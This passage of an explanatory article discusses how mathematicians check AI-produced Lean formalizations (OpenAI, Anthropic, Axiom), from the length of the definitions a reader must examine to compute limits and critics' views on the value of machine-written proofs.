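Only the OpenAI row gives a rate, and that rate covers one obvious kind of mismatch. The other 87% of the files may include statements that differ from the paper in smaller ways. Seven specialists in formal proof, including Avigad and Buzzard, wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that many of OpenAI's paired versions "diverge in subtle or significant ways", but they didn't give a number. In mid-November Xena still described the comparison as unfinished for many of the papers, though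 it saw no reason to expect failures.

The results suggest rapid improvement between May and November. But the projects are very different, and the experts' approval of a whole project does not mean that anyone has read every definition. The work of reading them depends on how much new vocabulary a statement needs.

| Statement | What a reader has to check |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's result on the Riemann zeta function | nine lines, which use Mathlib's own definition of the function |
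| Classification of finite simple groups | about 5,600 lines of definitions, within more than 250,000 lines of imported code |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib |

The first theorem is about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are spaced. An expert can read its statement in a few minutes, and people have carefully checked the definition in Mathlib. The second theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups, including 26 exceptional ones called the sporadic groups. Mathlib does not yet define most of the sporadic groups, and the start-up Axiom used AI-written definitions for them. According to Xena's post, its writer has met nobody who claims to have checked these definitions carefully.

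According to Xena, the proof itself is the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right. If the code had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the true group would probably have been missing from the list, making the theorem false and unprovable. This is a good argument against errors that make the list too short, but not against errors that make it too long. If the definition of one family on the list accidentally included every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivially true. The length of Axiom's proof makes such a large error unlikely, but a reader can rule it out only by reading the definitions.

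Compiling the code can be an obstacle too. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines. He declined to make any claim about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there.

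A second language model could compare the statements faster than a person, but it might repeat the misreading that caused the error, as a model might when it checks its own code.

### Whether a checked proof is enough

For some results, checking by computer seems to be the only practical way to settle whether they are true. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes (for example, 11 = 3 + 3 + 5). The proof had problems, and the repaired version ran to more than 500 pages. Lean is appealing in such a case because nobody has to rely on the author's reputation or the referees' patience. A formal check confirmed the result in November 2026. The proof of the classification theorem took up tens of thousands of pages, which no single person had fully understood. Axiom reported finding 96 errors in 47 published papers while formalizing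 it, all minor and correctable.

An OpenAI model proved that some solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, blow up in finite time. Avigad and colleagues call the written proof mostly incomprehensible, but they see little doubt that the result is correct. They credit the Lean version of the proof with a key role in that confidence.

The seven are much less impressed by formal proofs of theorems that nobody seriously doubted. They argue that these proofs are valuable only if people can use them to generalize a result, connect it with other fields or find better definitions. They expect Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem to have little lasting value, and Buzzard, one of the seven, is continuing with his own formalization of a more modern proof. In another case, the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize results about packing spheres in higher dimensions.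 Mathematicians already working on the problem tried to clean up the code, then found it easier to throw it away and start again, still with help from AI.

Avigad and colleagues also fear that mass production could weaken the incentives for good research. But they praise the machine-written mathematics in OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's on the zeros of the zeta function, because other mathematicians understood those results and built on them.

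A proof checker cannot resolve a dispute over who should do mathematics and why. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) objects to the release itself. It argues that mathematicians had not asked for the work and that an advisory group had already said AI companies should not test advanced problems on their internal models. In its announcement the day before, OpenAI had said it was important to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics so that it could develop tools for the field faster. It had also said that it had drawn on the same group's advice and would fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results.

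The case for checked proofs is very strong on correctness, because a valid proof of the right statement establishes the theorem whether or not anyone can follow the argument. The critics are right that mathematicians want more from a proof than truth. Checking also still requires some human understanding, because someone has to know enough about zeta functions or finite groups to recognise the right statement. But reading nine lines, or even 5,600, is far less work than following the whole proof.

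Taylor's post gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check their own papers in Lean. Mathematicians who do this know what they meant to prove when they compare the theorem in the paper with its Lean version. OpenAI's manuscripts have no human author, so specialists in each field will have to make that comparison.
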